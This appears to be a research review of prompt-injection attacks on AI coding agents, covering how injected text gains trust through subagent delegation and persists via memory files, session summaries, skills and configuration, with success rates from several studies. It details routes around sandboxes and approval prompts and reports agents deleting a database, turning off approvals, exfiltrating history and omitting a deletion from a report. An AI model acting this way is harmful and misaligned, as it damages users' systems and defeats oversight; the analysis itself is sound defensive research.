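A score of 13 out of 13 is less impressive when each objective allows ten attempts. The attack succeeded in 31.7% of attempts on Claude Code, and at that rate ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 98% of the time. The per-attempt rate better reflects the risk to a user who opens one hostile repository. By that measure, Codex was much more vulnerable than Claude Code, since the attack worked on Codex on the first attempt every time. However, He and colleagues used a subtler version of the attack on Claude Code, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

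Of 134 attempted attacks, 53 failed before the task reached a subagent and only three failed afterwards, so the main agent was almost the only obstacle. Subagents in Kimi, OpenCode and Gemini CLI occasionally inspected the script and asked the user for confirmation, but most simply ran it.

In one case, a Claude Code subagent ran a script that deleted the application's database, then reported the deletion and asked whether it was intended. He et al. take this as a sign that models may follow instructions in the user role even when they recognize the harm. But the subagent raised the concern only after running the script, so it may not have known beforehand that the script would delete the database.

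Automatic permission reviewers, which rely on the same role labels, also approved harmful actions because they treated the relabelled text as the user's own request.

### Installed definitions, goals and schedules

The experiment with subagent definitions had two stages. The first used delegation to run an installation script, which added the attacker's subagent and changed a memory file so that the main agent would give that subagent ordinary work. With full access, installation succeeded in all trials in Gemini CLI and OpenCode and in 84.6% of trials in Kimi. In the second stage, the user asked the agent to start the to-do application's server. The main agent passed this task to the installed subagent, whose system prompt contained an instruction to add harmful code to the server.

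An attacker who can run an installation script could already do much of the damage with that script. The second stage is therefore better evidence of how models respond to a hostile system prompt than of what an attacker gains by installing one.

He et al. wrote an explicit version of the definition, with the harmful code in the system prompt, and a concealed version, whose system prompt only referred to a separate script.

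| Harness | Explicit version, objectives of 13 | Concealed version, objectives of 13 | Concealed version, success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0 | 13 | 86.7% |
| Codex | 7 | 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | 8 | 13 | 86.7% |
| Qwen Code | 11 | 13 | 65.0% |
| Kimi | 7 | 13 | 86.7% |
| OpenCode | 13 | 13 | 86.7% |

The preprint's text lists Claude Code's success rate for the concealed version as 100%, but it also reports 13 successes in 15 attempts, which is the 86.7% shown here.

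Claude Code scored zero with the explicit version, which is strong evidence that the system role isn't enough by itself. The model refused to make the change because it considered it unrelated to starting a server. OpenCode went from one objective with the best baseline to 13 with an explicit system prompt. The role probably contributed to that increase, but the instructions also differed, since the baseline's was to run a script and the definition's was to edit some code.

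The concealed version's successes are harder to attribute to the role. Its system prompt listed the steps of the job but didn't include inspecting the script, so the model had little reason to find out what the script did. A fair comparison would put equally concealed instructions in a tool result, but the preprint reports no such test. It does cite *Friendly Fire*, by Milanov and Khlaaf, as evidence that attacks similar to the *MCPTox* baseline can succeed when obfuscation hides the harmful behavior from the model. Concealment might therefore have produced many of these successes even without a trusted role.

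A smaller test covered goals in Codex and scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. All 13 objectives succeeded in each of these four cases, which is good evidence that the weakness isn't limited to subagents. The preprint doesn't give the number of attempts for these cases, so their reliability can't be compared with that of delegation.

### Role change or lost context?

He and colleagues conclude that the higher role changes the model's decision, but delegation also changes the context. The subagent starts fresh, without the files the main agent had read (such as the server's code in the Codex example), any suspicions the main agent had formed, or the user's original request.

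There are two possible roles and two possible histories, which makes four combinations. The experiments cover only two of them.

| | Full history | Fresh context |
|---|---|---|
| Request in the tool role | baseline attacks | not tested |
| Request in the user role | not tested | delegation attacks |

The two tested combinations, at the top left and bottom right, differ in both role and history. To isolate the effect of role, an experiment would change only the role and keep the history and the exact words of the request the same. Running it with both the full history and a fresh context would show how much the history matters. If a subagent in a fresh context ran the script just as readily when the request came in a tool result, the lost history would be the better explanation. A run in which a real user makes the same request would give a sensible upper limit for compliance.

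The wording has to stay fixed because delegation usually changes both the wording and the role. A suspicious request in a long README passage may reach the subagent as a short, plain order. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), short instructions are likely to be user messages, while structured data is likely to be tool output. A delegated task therefore resembles a user message in style as well as in role, and Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests that style could account for part of the result.

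The providers' message formats make a perfect control difficult. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) tried to compare false claims in tool results with similar claims in plain text, using Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's format requires a tool result to follow its tool call and to come before any ordinary text in the same message. The tool results therefore also differed from the plain text in being linked to a call and coming first. An experiment on delegation through this interface would have the same problem, but it could still match the wording and the rest of the history, which would be a big improvement.

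*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) shows that a paired comparison is practical. It presented the same content as a tool result, a user message or retrieved text and compared the model's answers item by item. Models adopted wrong answers from a code-running tool about 38 percentage points less often when the same answers were presented as user messages. For a search tool, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The study tested factual answers rather than harmful instructions, but its results suggest that roles do not form a simple scale of trust. A model may believe a tool's output more than a user's claim and still be more willing to follow the user's instructions.

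It is unclear whether losing the conversation history makes a subagent more or less vulnerable to attack. *ClawSafety* (2026) found that attacks succeeded less often in shorter conversations. The success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 77.5% after 64 turns and 50.0% after ten, and the rate against GPT-5.1 was 95.0% and 75.0%. The paper's explanation is that longer conversations taught the agent the team's habits and relationships, which made it more willing to follow instructions from sources it had come to trust. If so, a subagent with no history should be more cautious. But the sample was only eight cases, and their history built up trust in colleagues. When a main agent has just read a server's malicious code, its history gives it reason to distrust the server, and a subagent without that history might be less cautious.

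*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of lost history. It studied harmful skills that work in pairs, where one sets up the conditions for the other. Splitting the pair across two sessions raised the attack's success rate from 52.4% to 63.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 68.3% to 95.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving the second session a summary of the first hardly changed the success rate among runs in which the agent either carried out the harmful step or refused it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the increase occurs because the agent accepts the earlier session's work as settled, not because it lacks information.

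If the same is true of delegation, giving a subagent the main agent's history might not make it much safer. The evidence is indirect, though, because no text changed role in these tests, and a summary can leave out the detail that would have made the agent suspicious.

The Codex goals may be the best evidence in He and colleagues' experiments that the message role matters. The harness sends a goal back to the same agent, so if Codex keeps the earlier conversation between turns, as it normally does, the agent still has its history. All 13 objectives succeeded anyway, so lost context would then be a poor explanation. But creating a goal also changes the wording, and the harness may repeat the goal several times. The agent might also have started on the task as soon as it created the goal, before the text returned as a user message.

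The change of role probably helps the attacker, especially since *Position, Role or Label?* found that a real developer message could carry more weight than labelled user text. How much it helps in delegation is unknown. If the wrong role is the main reason these attacks succeed, correcting the label should stop most of them. But if they succeed mainly because the subagent starts with a fresh context, it might still run the script with the correct label, since nothing in its context suggests a problem.

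### Other studies of delegation between agents

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, had earlier reported a similar pattern. They tested whether agents built on 18 models would run malware. Seventeen models did so when the instruction was in the user's prompt, 15 when it was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved, and all 18 when another agent passed it on. They attribute this to trust between agents, and say they isolated that trust as the only relevant factor by keeping each agent's internal structure the same.

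The comparison has the same confounds of wording and context as the later experiments. The first agent passed on the bare command without the attacker's conspicuous demands to execute it at once, so the second agent saw fewer signs of an attack. The second agent also had a different system prompt, which told it that other agents would invoke it to complete operations. A model counted as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once in up to 18 attempts, so the difference of three models between the last two conditions could come from fairly small differences in how often each attack worked. The models were all from mid-2025 or earlier.

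*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found a lower success rate, 31%, for injections carried in messages between agents. This figure covers four methods, including one that imitates the formatting of system messages, so it doesn't measure delegation alone. Still, it suggests that the near-certain success after delegation in the coding harnesses may not apply to every multi-agent system.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally don't train models to question a user's authority when they receive an instruction. This plausibly explains why a subagent trusts its task and carries it out without checking the source, which is another version of the confused deputy problem.

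Delegation can also hide an attack from the main agent. In a case from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a user asked for Python advice from a local page that contained an injected instruction to delete a file. One subagent read the page and deleted the file. A second, meant to check the first one's work, read the page and ran the same deletion command. The main agent accepted both reports, and its final answer didn't mention the deletion. The injected instruction didn't need to gain a higher role, because the subagents followed it straight from the page. This is only one run, but it shows that a subagent's fresh context, which keeps it from seeing the source of its task, can also keep the main agent from seeing what the subagent did.

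However, harnesses differ in whether a subagent starts with a fresh context. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) found in *When Child Inherits* that OpenClaw can start a subagent with a copy of the main agent's full context, including the chat history. In Hermes Agent and Agent Zero, every subagent starts from a set prompt for one job. Inheriting the history preserves evidence about where a task came from, but it also copies any injected text into the subagent. If the main agent later drops that text, a subagent that is already running keeps its copy.

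OpenClaw's inherited contexts could supply one of the missing combinations, a delegated request with the full history still present. The harness would have to deliver the request as a user message, and experimenters would have to compare it with the same request in a tool result. Cai and colleagues tested whether injected text spreads to subagents, so their results don't settle how much the role matters.

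## How does injected text outlive the session in which it arrived?

A subagent's context disappears when its task ends, and the main agent's disappears when the user closes the session. Injected text disappears with the context unless the agent or the harness has saved a copy. The copy can be a goal or a scheduled task, but most other copies are files that the harness reads at launch.

### Write, then reload

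Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported, and the stranger wrote in the report that the tests need data from a certain server. The report arrives as a tool result with session scope. The agent writes the claim into the project's memory file as a note on how to run the tests. The user closes the session, which removes the report from the context. The next time somebody starts the agent in that project, the harness loads the memory file, and the model receives the claim as one of the project's standing instructions.

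Deleting the report after the agent has written the note doesn't help, because the harness now reads only the note. The attacker may delete the report to hide the note's origin. Memory files don't normally record where their contents came from, so a user who later finds the note may think a colleague wrote it.

Where the injected text is saved determines what the user has to delete. If the only copy is in a memory file inside a downloaded repository, deleting the repository removes it. A copy in the user's home directory remains after the repository is gone, as in Li and colleagues' Gemini CLI case. If a team keeps its memory file under version control, somebody may also commit the changed file and spread the injected text to the rest of the team.

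| Where the copy is | What writes it | When it takes effect | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project memory file | the agent | usually at the next launch, sooner in some harnesses | one project |
| User-wide memory file | the agent, directly or through a memory tool | usually at the next launch, sooner in some harnesses | all projects |
| Summary of past sessions | a model that the harness calls | in later sessions | depends on the product |
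| Skill | the agent | within the session, if the harness watches the folder | one project or all projects |
| Configuration file | the agent | usually at the next launch | one project or all projects |

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways an outsider's text gets written to lasting memory. The agent may obey an instruction in the text to remember something. It may follow a standing rule in its system prompt, such as to save anything relevant. A model may summarize the conversation when the context fills up or the session ends. Finally, the agent may turn a job it has just finished into a skill.

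The attacker's text must include a command if the agent will save the text only when told to. If the agent saves information under a standing rule, a plausible false statement may be enough, like the one about the test server. Training a model to ignore instructions in tool results probably does little to prevent this, because saving useful facts is part of the agent's job.

Dash and colleagues tested six classes of attack on OpenClaw and Hermes Agent and reported an average success rate of 50.46%. They counted an attack as successful when the attacker's instruction, or a paraphrase of it, ended up in memory, so the rate doesn't necessarily measure how often the agents later followed the instruction. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that read and wrote memory more readily.

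### Memory tools outside the sandbox

A sandbox often limits the agent to changing files in the current project. This should stop injected text from spreading beyond that project's memory file, but Li and colleagues found that sandboxes often leave the harness's memory folders unprotected. In Gemini CLI, for example, the agent can use a built-in memory tool to save a note for all projects, and the tool writes it to the memory file in the user's home directory even with the sandbox on.

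This exception makes sense because a user who asks the agent to always write short commit messages probably wants that in every project, and a tool confined to one project's folder couldn't save the preference for the others. But the tool receives the same kind of call whether the note came from the user or from a stranger's README. If a user turns on the sandbox because they distrust a repository, it may protect them from the repository's programs but still let its text into all their other projects.

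An edit to CLAUDE.md doesn't normally take effect at once, so a Claude Code user may have some time to notice injected text copied into the file. Cline and Gemini CLI reload memory files during work, so text can go from a tool result into a memory file and back into the context in a more trusted role within a single task, without a restart. The copy also remains in the file for later sessions.

### Automatic summaries

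An agent that never edits a memory file can still carry injected text into later sessions if the harness summarizes its sessions. *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates this on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. When memory is on, the service has a model summarize the user's goals and the agent's actions at the end of each session, then adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions. Developers can set the service to keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

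Unit 42 demonstrated an attack on a travel assistant it built with Amazon's Nova Premier model. An attacker persuades a user to give the assistant a link to a web page with hidden instructions. The assistant reads the page and answers normally, because the instructions are aimed at the model that will summarize the session. That model includes the instructions in its summary, and in a later session the assistant silently sends the user's conversation history to the attacker's server.

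The text moves from a tool result to the system role and from one session to all of that user's later ones, so this is both message-role and cross-scope escalation. The user has very little to notice, because the agent doesn't ask to write a file and its answer in the first session looks ordinary.

Unit 42 reports no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the route exists but not how reliable it is. Unit 42 used Amazon's default prompts and left Guardrails, Bedrock's optional safety filter, off. Amazon replied that turning on the filter's prompt-attack protection is an easy and effective solution. Unit 42 says such filters can help, and attributes the problem to language models in general rather than to a flaw in Bedrock.

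Dash and colleagues describe two ways to influence a summary without giving instructions to the model that writes it. An attacker can repeat a claim across several sources, because the model may treat repetition as a sign of importance. An attacker can also make the content long enough to fill the context, which triggers summarization while the hostile text is still there. Summaries usually don't separate trusted sources from untrusted ones, so a web page's claim can appear beside the user's own preferences.

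Coding harnesses have similar summaries. Codex loads one as a developer message, so if an outsider's text got into it, that text would outrank the user's messages in every project.

### Skills and configuration

An agent that writes its own skills can save injected text as part of a procedure. Suppose it follows a web page's setup guide that includes one hostile step, then saves the whole job as a skill. The agent will repeat that step whenever it uses the skill for a similar job. Some agents revise their skills after using them. Dash and colleagues argue that this can make the problem worse, because an agent may take a run without errors as proof that every step was right. Later revisions may then depend on the hostile step, which makes it harder to remove.

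Configuration files can also store text for the model, but their hooks and approval settings may be more useful to an attacker. A malicious instruction in a memory file works only if the model follows it, but once the agent has written a malicious hook into a configuration file, the hook's command runs without the model having to follow any further instruction.

Li and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 harnesses could change their own configuration in fully automatic mode, in which the agent acts mostly without asking for approval. Claude Code and Aider still asked the user first. This count measures only whether the harness allows the edit, and a model may still refuse one that looks malicious, as happened in Kaplan's tests.

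Injected text can persist even when the agent isn't in fully automatic mode. In the attack where Cline mistook a quoted issue report for a request to write a file, the user had allowed the agent only to read and edit files. The quoted text made Cline write a memory file and change its own configuration to approve commands and tool servers automatically. After a restart, another issue report could have used the same trick to make Cline run commands without asking the user.

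### One agent changing another's settings

Preventing an agent from changing its own configuration doesn't help if a second agent can change it. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that an injected instruction could make GitHub Copilot edit its own settings and turn off approval requests. Developers of some agents responded by restricting such edits. In September 2025, Rehberger reported that attackers could get around these restrictions when several agents ran on the same computer, because an injection in one agent could make it change another's settings (Willison, 2025, *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*).

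The second agent loads the changed settings during its normal startup, so it doesn't have to read the attacker's text. With fewer restrictions, it may then be able to change the first agent's settings in return. Rehberger called the attack practical with the tools and defaults of the time.

It still worked in Kaplan's tests of Claude Code and Codex six months later, partly because a sandbox can protect an agent's own settings while leaving the other agent's project settings writable. Willison responded that he should get into the habit of running agents in a locked-down container. This would limit the damage to the rest of the computer, but two agents sharing a container and a project could presumably still change each other's settings.

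### How often do agents retrieve and obey stored text?

For stored text to affect a later task, the agent has to have saved it, the harness has to load it, and the model has to follow it. In symbols:

P(effect) = P(stored) × P(loaded | stored) × P(followed | loaded)

Most of the measurements come from office assistants that store their memory in a database and search it for entries relevant to each new request. A coding harness usually loads a whole memory file instead.

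Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested five memory systems with four models. Each system first built up memories of a simulated five-day work week. An attacker then sent an email or calendar invitation, such as one falsely claiming that a colleague's address had changed. Later, the user made an ordinary request that involved the false information, such as asking the agent to email that colleague. They ran each of the 16 scenarios five times.

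The agents stored the attacker's text about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. The preprint is slightly unclear about whether the 60% covers all runs or only those in which the agent retrieved the text. Agents using GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash retrieved the text around 94% of the time on average. The lowest rate of acting on the text was 28%, for ExpeL with Llama 3.1 8B. ExpeL stores records of past attempts at tasks, and Torres and colleagues think it treats a stored memory more as an example than as an authority.

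These systems save most of what they receive, so a high storage rate is to be expected. A coding agent, by contrast, usually has to decide to edit a file, which gives it a chance to refuse. The scenarios also favored the attacker in the second stage, since each one ended with the kind of request the attacker had prepared for. When Torres and colleagues used a standard prompt injection that wasn't written to match a later request, the agents stored it about as often but acted on it later in at most 16.7% of cases.

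Polite or factual wording also made the stored text hard to detect. A model asked to look for prompt injections caught 85% of the messages written as firm instructions but only 6% of those written as facts or polite requests. This is a problem for anyone relying on an ordinary injection detector to protect memory. However, the study covers only email and calendars and leaves code repositories for future work.

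*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed the attacker's text for longer. It put the text in one tool result, usually in the first session, and then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks in separate sessions. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. The storage column gives the percentage of runs, and the other columns give the percentage of later tasks.

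| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved | Followed | Followed, optimized text | Followed, memory already full of harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 | 5.3 |

The agent usually didn't follow the text even when it retrieved it. It followed the original text in about 23% of the tasks where it retrieved it, except with Mem0, where it did so in 14%. Most of the difference between A-MEM and Graphiti therefore came from how often they retrieved the text. Another model wrote the optimized version using a description of the memory system and feedback from test runs. This version roughly tripled the rate for Letta but made little difference for Graphiti.

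These rates are well below the 60% that Torres and colleagues found, probably in part because Yang and colleagues counted every later task rather than one chosen to suit the attack. For the table's last column, they first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations, then used a different series of tasks that mixed four kinds of work. With many other memories stored, the agent retrieved the attacker's text less often.

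Even when an agent rarely follows injected text in any one task, it can still do so at least once in many runs. With Memora and a full memory, the agent followed the attacker's text in only 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45.2% of runs. The effect can also first appear in a later session. With Graphiti and the optimized text, the agent followed the instruction in the original session in 4.3% of runs, but in at least one later session in 30.1%. A user who sees nothing wrong in the original session therefore can't assume that the text was harmless.

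Of the five systems, Letta is probably the closest to a coding harness, because its core memory is always in the context. In a series of up to 60 tasks that started with an empty memory, the agent with Letta kept following the injected text about 15% of the time, while the rate fell with the other four systems. When the memory was already full, the agent with Letta never followed the text. Yang and colleagues suggest that the text mostly failed to get into the core memory.

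When an agent edits a memory file, it adds text to the part that the harness always loads, so the text is almost certain to be loaded for as long as it stays there. The model may follow it much more or less often than these figures suggest, because neither study compared message roles. Some coding harnesses also limit how much of a memory file they load. Claude Code, for example, loads only the start of the index file for its automatic notes, so a line further down might never reach the model.

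An agent can also copy stored text into new records. If it follows a stored instruction and then records what it did, the new record may contain the instruction too. In MemoryDojo's runs with the original text, the agent retrieved such copies in 18% to 40% of the tasks where it retrieved the attacker's text at all. It usually retrieved the original entry too, but sometimes it found only a later copy. A user who deletes the original entry may therefore also have to search everything the agent has saved since.

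## How common are these routes, and how often do they work in tests?

Li and colleagues used CORA (Context Risk Analyzer), a tool that analyzes a harness's code, to count the routes in 12 harnesses. For Claude Code, they took the code from a file that Anthropic had distributed with version 2.1.88.

### Finding and checking the sources

CORA starts by having a coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, read the harness's code. The agent looks for the point where the harness has assembled its starting context but hasn't yet processed the user's first message. This separates sources that load at launch from those that load during work. The agent then lists every context source it can find, along with the role and scope it expects each to have. If the same kind of file can load from two places with different scopes, such as a CLAUDE.md in the project and another in the home directory, CORA counts two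 sources.

A model can invent sources that don't exist, so CORA tests each one. It modifies the harness to record every request the harness sends to its model. Another model writes a recipe for setting up the source, for example by creating a file or a small tool server. An ordinary program follows the recipe and inserts a random marker string that the recipe-writing model never sees. CORA then launches the harness, usually with the message "hello", and determines the source's role from where the marker appears in the request.

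CORA finds a source's scope by launching the harness twice in the same project and once in a different folder. If the marker appears in all three launches, the source has user-wide scope. If it appears only in the two project launches, the source has project scope, and if it appears only in the first launch, the source has session scope.

The marker test is strong evidence for the sources it confirms, because a random string is very unlikely to get into a request by accident. But it can't reveal sources that the first step missed. To estimate how many were missed, Li and colleagues spent 40 person-hours listing the sources in two harnesses by hand. CORA had found 28 of the 30 sources in Codex, with no false reports, and 38 of the 42 in Gemini CLI, with one false report. If it did about as well on the other ten harnesses, it missed around 40 sources in total. The real number could be higher,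 since the human reviewers may also have overlooked some of the sources CORA missed.

### What CORA found

CORA proposed 463 sources and confirmed 282. It couldn't set up a working test for 20, and it dropped the other 161 because an outsider couldn't put an arbitrary instruction in them, as with the vendor's built-in text. Li and colleagues reviewed those 161 and judged that CORA had been wrong about five.

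Of the confirmed sources, 97 were in configuration, 79 in third-party components, 68 in memory and instruction files, and 38 in environment information. The table gives their roles and scopes for four harnesses and for all 12.

| Harness | Sources | System | User | Assistant | Tool | Session | Project | User-wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
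| Codex | 20 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemini CLI | 27 | 17 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 7 |
| OpenClaw | 41 | 33 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 33 | 7 |
| All 12 | 282 | 183 | 60 | 9 | 30 | 27 | 181 | 74 |

Almost two thirds of the sources reach the model in the system role, a figure that probably includes developer messages. Outsiders can't necessarily write to all of these sources, since a settings file that only the user edits counts the same as a file that arrives with a stranger's repository. The inventory is still useful for checking a harness, and Li and colleagues want vendors to publish such lists themselves.

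The low numbers in the tool and session columns are surprising, because text from a web page should normally have both the tool role and session scope. CORA confirmed no tool-role source in Claude Code, Aider or Pi-mono, and no session source in Codex or Gemini CLI. It may have left out ordinary tool output in some harnesses. In others, it may have given a tool result the scope of the underlying file or server that persists between launches.

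### Testing a route in two runs

Of the 1,761 candidate routes that CORA formed from the confirmed sources, 940 raise only the role, 640 only the scope and 181 both.

CORA tests each route in two runs. Before the first run, it puts an instruction in the less trusted or narrower source telling the agent to write text in the other source and explaining the format that source needs. In the second run, with the original instruction removed, CORA checks whether the harness loads the new text and whether the agent shows the harmless test behavior, such as adding a tag to its response.

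With GPT-5.5, 1,315 routes (75%) delivered the text, and 1,034 (59%) also produced the test behavior. The counts for the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini were similar, at 1,284 and 1,028. Li and colleagues also tested Claude Code and Gemini CLI, each with its maker's models. The last column is calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Harness (routes) | Model | Text delivered | Behavior produced | Behavior when delivered |
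|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (51) | GPT-5.5 | 45 (88%) | 38 (75%) | 84% |
| Claude Code (51) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 (78%) | 40 (78%) | 100% |
| Claude Code (51) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 (71%) | 31 (61%) | 86% |
| Gemini CLI (102) | GPT-5.5 | 102 (100%) | 65 (64%) | 64% |
| Gemini CLI (102) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 (88%) | 65 (64%) | 72% |
| Gemini CLI (102) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 (80%) | 65 (64%) | 79% |
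| Codex (127) | GPT-5.5 | 92 (72%) | 80 (63%) | 87% |
| Cline (103) | GPT-5.5 | 94 (91%) | 80 (78%) | 85% |
| OpenClaw (468) | GPT-5.5 | 225 (48%) | 222 (47%) | 99% |
| Aider (62) | GPT-5.5 | 42 (68%) | 24 (39%) | 57% |

The harness makers' own models delivered the text less often than GPT-5.5 did in the same harness. The destinations were the same, so the difference probably comes from the first run, when the model has to follow the instruction to write the text. Some other routes failed because the destination couldn't hold a full sentence. Others failed because the harness loads the destination only under certain conditions, such as when the user has turned on a feature or installed a plugin, and the injected instruction couldn't create those conditions.

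In OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 followed nearly every instruction that reached it, so delivery was almost the only obstacle. In Aider, it ignored over 40% of the delivered instructions. Li and colleagues don't report running any route more than once per model, so differences of a few routes may be due to chance.

### From routes to risk

The number of routes grows much faster than the number of sources. A harness with five sources that an outsider might reach and four trusted ones has 20 routes. Adding a fifth trusted source creates five more, and stopping the agent from writing to one of the trusted sources removes five. OpenClaw has about twice as many sources as Codex but nearly four times as many routes. OpenClaw, OpenCode and Goose together account for over half of the 1,761 routes.

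A single fix may close dozens of routes. A similar analysis, *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026), traced text from skills to the functions that carry out an agent's actions. It found 1,566 candidate paths in 11 agents, which fell into only 202 groups when sorted by the function at the end. Li and colleagues' routes would form at most 282 groups if sorted by destination, because CORA confirmed only 282 sources.

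Most of the routes also start with text that already has the assistant, user or system role, so an attacker who can write only a web page can't use them directly. A tool-role source can start at most one route to each of the other sources in its harness. Adding up these maximums, and capping each harness at the number of routes CORA found in it, gives at most 689 routes that start in the tool role, so at least 61% start in the other roles. An outsider can control some of these non-tool starting points, such as a memory file in a downloaded repository. None of the 51 routes in Claude Code starts in a tool result, so its high success rates don't show how often a web page could get the agent to edit CLAUDE.md.

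Li and colleagues describe their confirmed routes as a lower bound, because CORA uses a simple standard instruction and an attacker could write a better one or combine several routes. This is a good argument about how many routes exist, but it's much less convincing about how often a harmful attack would work, because a model has little reason to refuse to print a tag and the test instruction explained exactly how to write to the destination.

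The permission settings may have helped too. It's unclear from the preprint whether CORA turned off approval requests, but its scripts could set launch options and type into the terminal. An unattended test has to get past approval requests somehow, whereas a real user might refuse them.

### When the planted instruction is harmful

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested three instructions that a model does have reason to refuse: make every new Python file print the user's private SSH key (a login credential), install an old version of a package with known vulnerabilities, and recommend a particular credit card. They put one instruction in a file in an invented user's workspace, then gave Claude Code or Codex an ordinary task. Each percentage in the table comes from ten runs.

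| Harness and model | Expose the key | Install the package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never exposed the key in 70 sessions each, counting the tests with several sessions. That is stronger evidence of a zero rate than ten runs alone, although GPT-5.5 had already deleted the instruction before some of the later sessions. Both models usually installed the vulnerable package, which looked like normal project setup. A success rate measured with a harmless tag may therefore be far too high for obvious theft but about right for a harmful step that looks routine.

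The three columns aren't directly comparable, because each instruction was in a different file. The harness loaded the first file automatically, while the agent had to decide to read the other two. Results from ten runs are also noisy. GPT-5.5 installed the package in 80%, 80%, 50% and 40% of the first sessions in four sets of runs that appear to have started the same way.

GPT-5.2's zero for the package is misleading because the model treated the instruction as legitimate and told the user to install the package instead of installing it itself. In one case, it also moved the instruction from an ordinary file into AGENTS.md without being asked, which escalated the instruction's message role.

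Gadgil and colleagues planted the text themselves because, in early trials, untrusted content rarely made an agent overwrite its own memory files. They don't give a success rate. CORA had more success with Codex, where 72% of routes delivered the text with GPT-5.5, but its text was harmless and at most 57 of the 127 routes can have started in a tool result. The two findings could therefore both be right, in which case the first write is the hardest step for an outsider who controls only a web page.

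### Newer versions of the harnesses

No other team appears to have rerun CORA's tests, and the makers of three of the harnesses have since changed them. The closest test on newer versions is in *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026; not the *MCPTox* team). *MemHarmBench* tested Claude Code 2.1.228 and OpenClaw 2026.7.1, but with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are older than GPT-5.5. Like CORA's second run, it removed the attacker's content before starting a new session with an ordinary task.

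If the agent had saved the attacker's rule, it later made the attacker's choice in 59% to 63% of cases in Claude Code and 75% to 76% in OpenClaw. These figures exclude cases in which the agent didn't save the rule. In the first session, the user's task also asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the agent got a second prompt if it saved nothing the first time. Similarly, the 97.3% average that He and colleagues report covers only text that had already gained the user role.

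A smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues is a better test of the whole attack. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 5.5 ranked products, and a seller's page asked it to remember to put the worst one first in future. The agent saw the page once, and only its saved memory carried over to the next session. It saved the rule in 60% of runs and followed it later in 42.5% of all runs, compared with 2.5% when the page had no such request. Putting the request in an image made little difference. This is good evidence that text from a web page can still affect the later work of a recent version of Claude Code, but the experiment used one model and specially built pages, and the rule was mildly harmful.

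In another of their experiments, both harnesses saved the attacker's rule 25 to 30 percentage points more often when the promoted option belonged to the category the user had asked about. When four unrelated sessions came between the attack and the test, the share of runs in which Claude Code followed the rule fell by only five points.

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports that agents stored malicious instructions at similar rates across harnesses and models, from 61.7% to 77.5%. The stored text affected a later session in 30.8% to 92.5% of cases, a much wider range. This rate also depended on the task that triggered the instruction, and calendar tasks were near the top of the range.

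The harness seems to matter more than the model when the instruction looks harmless. In the main *MemHarmBench* tests, moving from Claude Code to OpenClaw raised the success rate by 12.5 or 17.0 points, while changing the model changed it by at most about three points. The two OpenAI models tested in CORA also had nearly equal totals, while GPT-5.5's success rate ranged from 39% in Aider to 78% in Cline. These comparisons don't isolate the harness's effect, because each harness has different routes and *MemHarmBench* carried memory over differently in its two harnesses. The model can matter a great deal when the instruction is openly harmful. In Claude Code, the instruction to expose the key worked in eight of ten runs with Haiku 4.5 and in none with Opus 4.7.

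## What can an attacker do once the text is trusted?

A trusted role gives text no new rights on the computer, so the harm the text can do depends on what the user has approved, what the harness permits and whether the model follows the text's instructions. Li and colleagues built five demonstrations, each combining several of their attack vectors in an ordinary work situation.

| Agent and task | What the user had approved | What the model had to choose | Rights the attack relied on |
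|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI explains a feature of a downloaded repository | work inside a sandbox | to save a note for all projects | the memory tool could write outside the sandbox |
| Codex reviews every pull request | automatic merging of whatever Codex passed | to follow the limits in an outsider's file | approving and merging code |
| Cline checks an issue report for injections | reading and editing files, but not running commands | to print the injected text, as the user had asked | editing any file, including Cline's own settings |
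| Claude Code fixes formatting while Aider runs in the background | merging an outsider's commits; Aider's watch mode | to add a comment (Claude Code), then to act on it (Aider) | both agents could edit the project's files |
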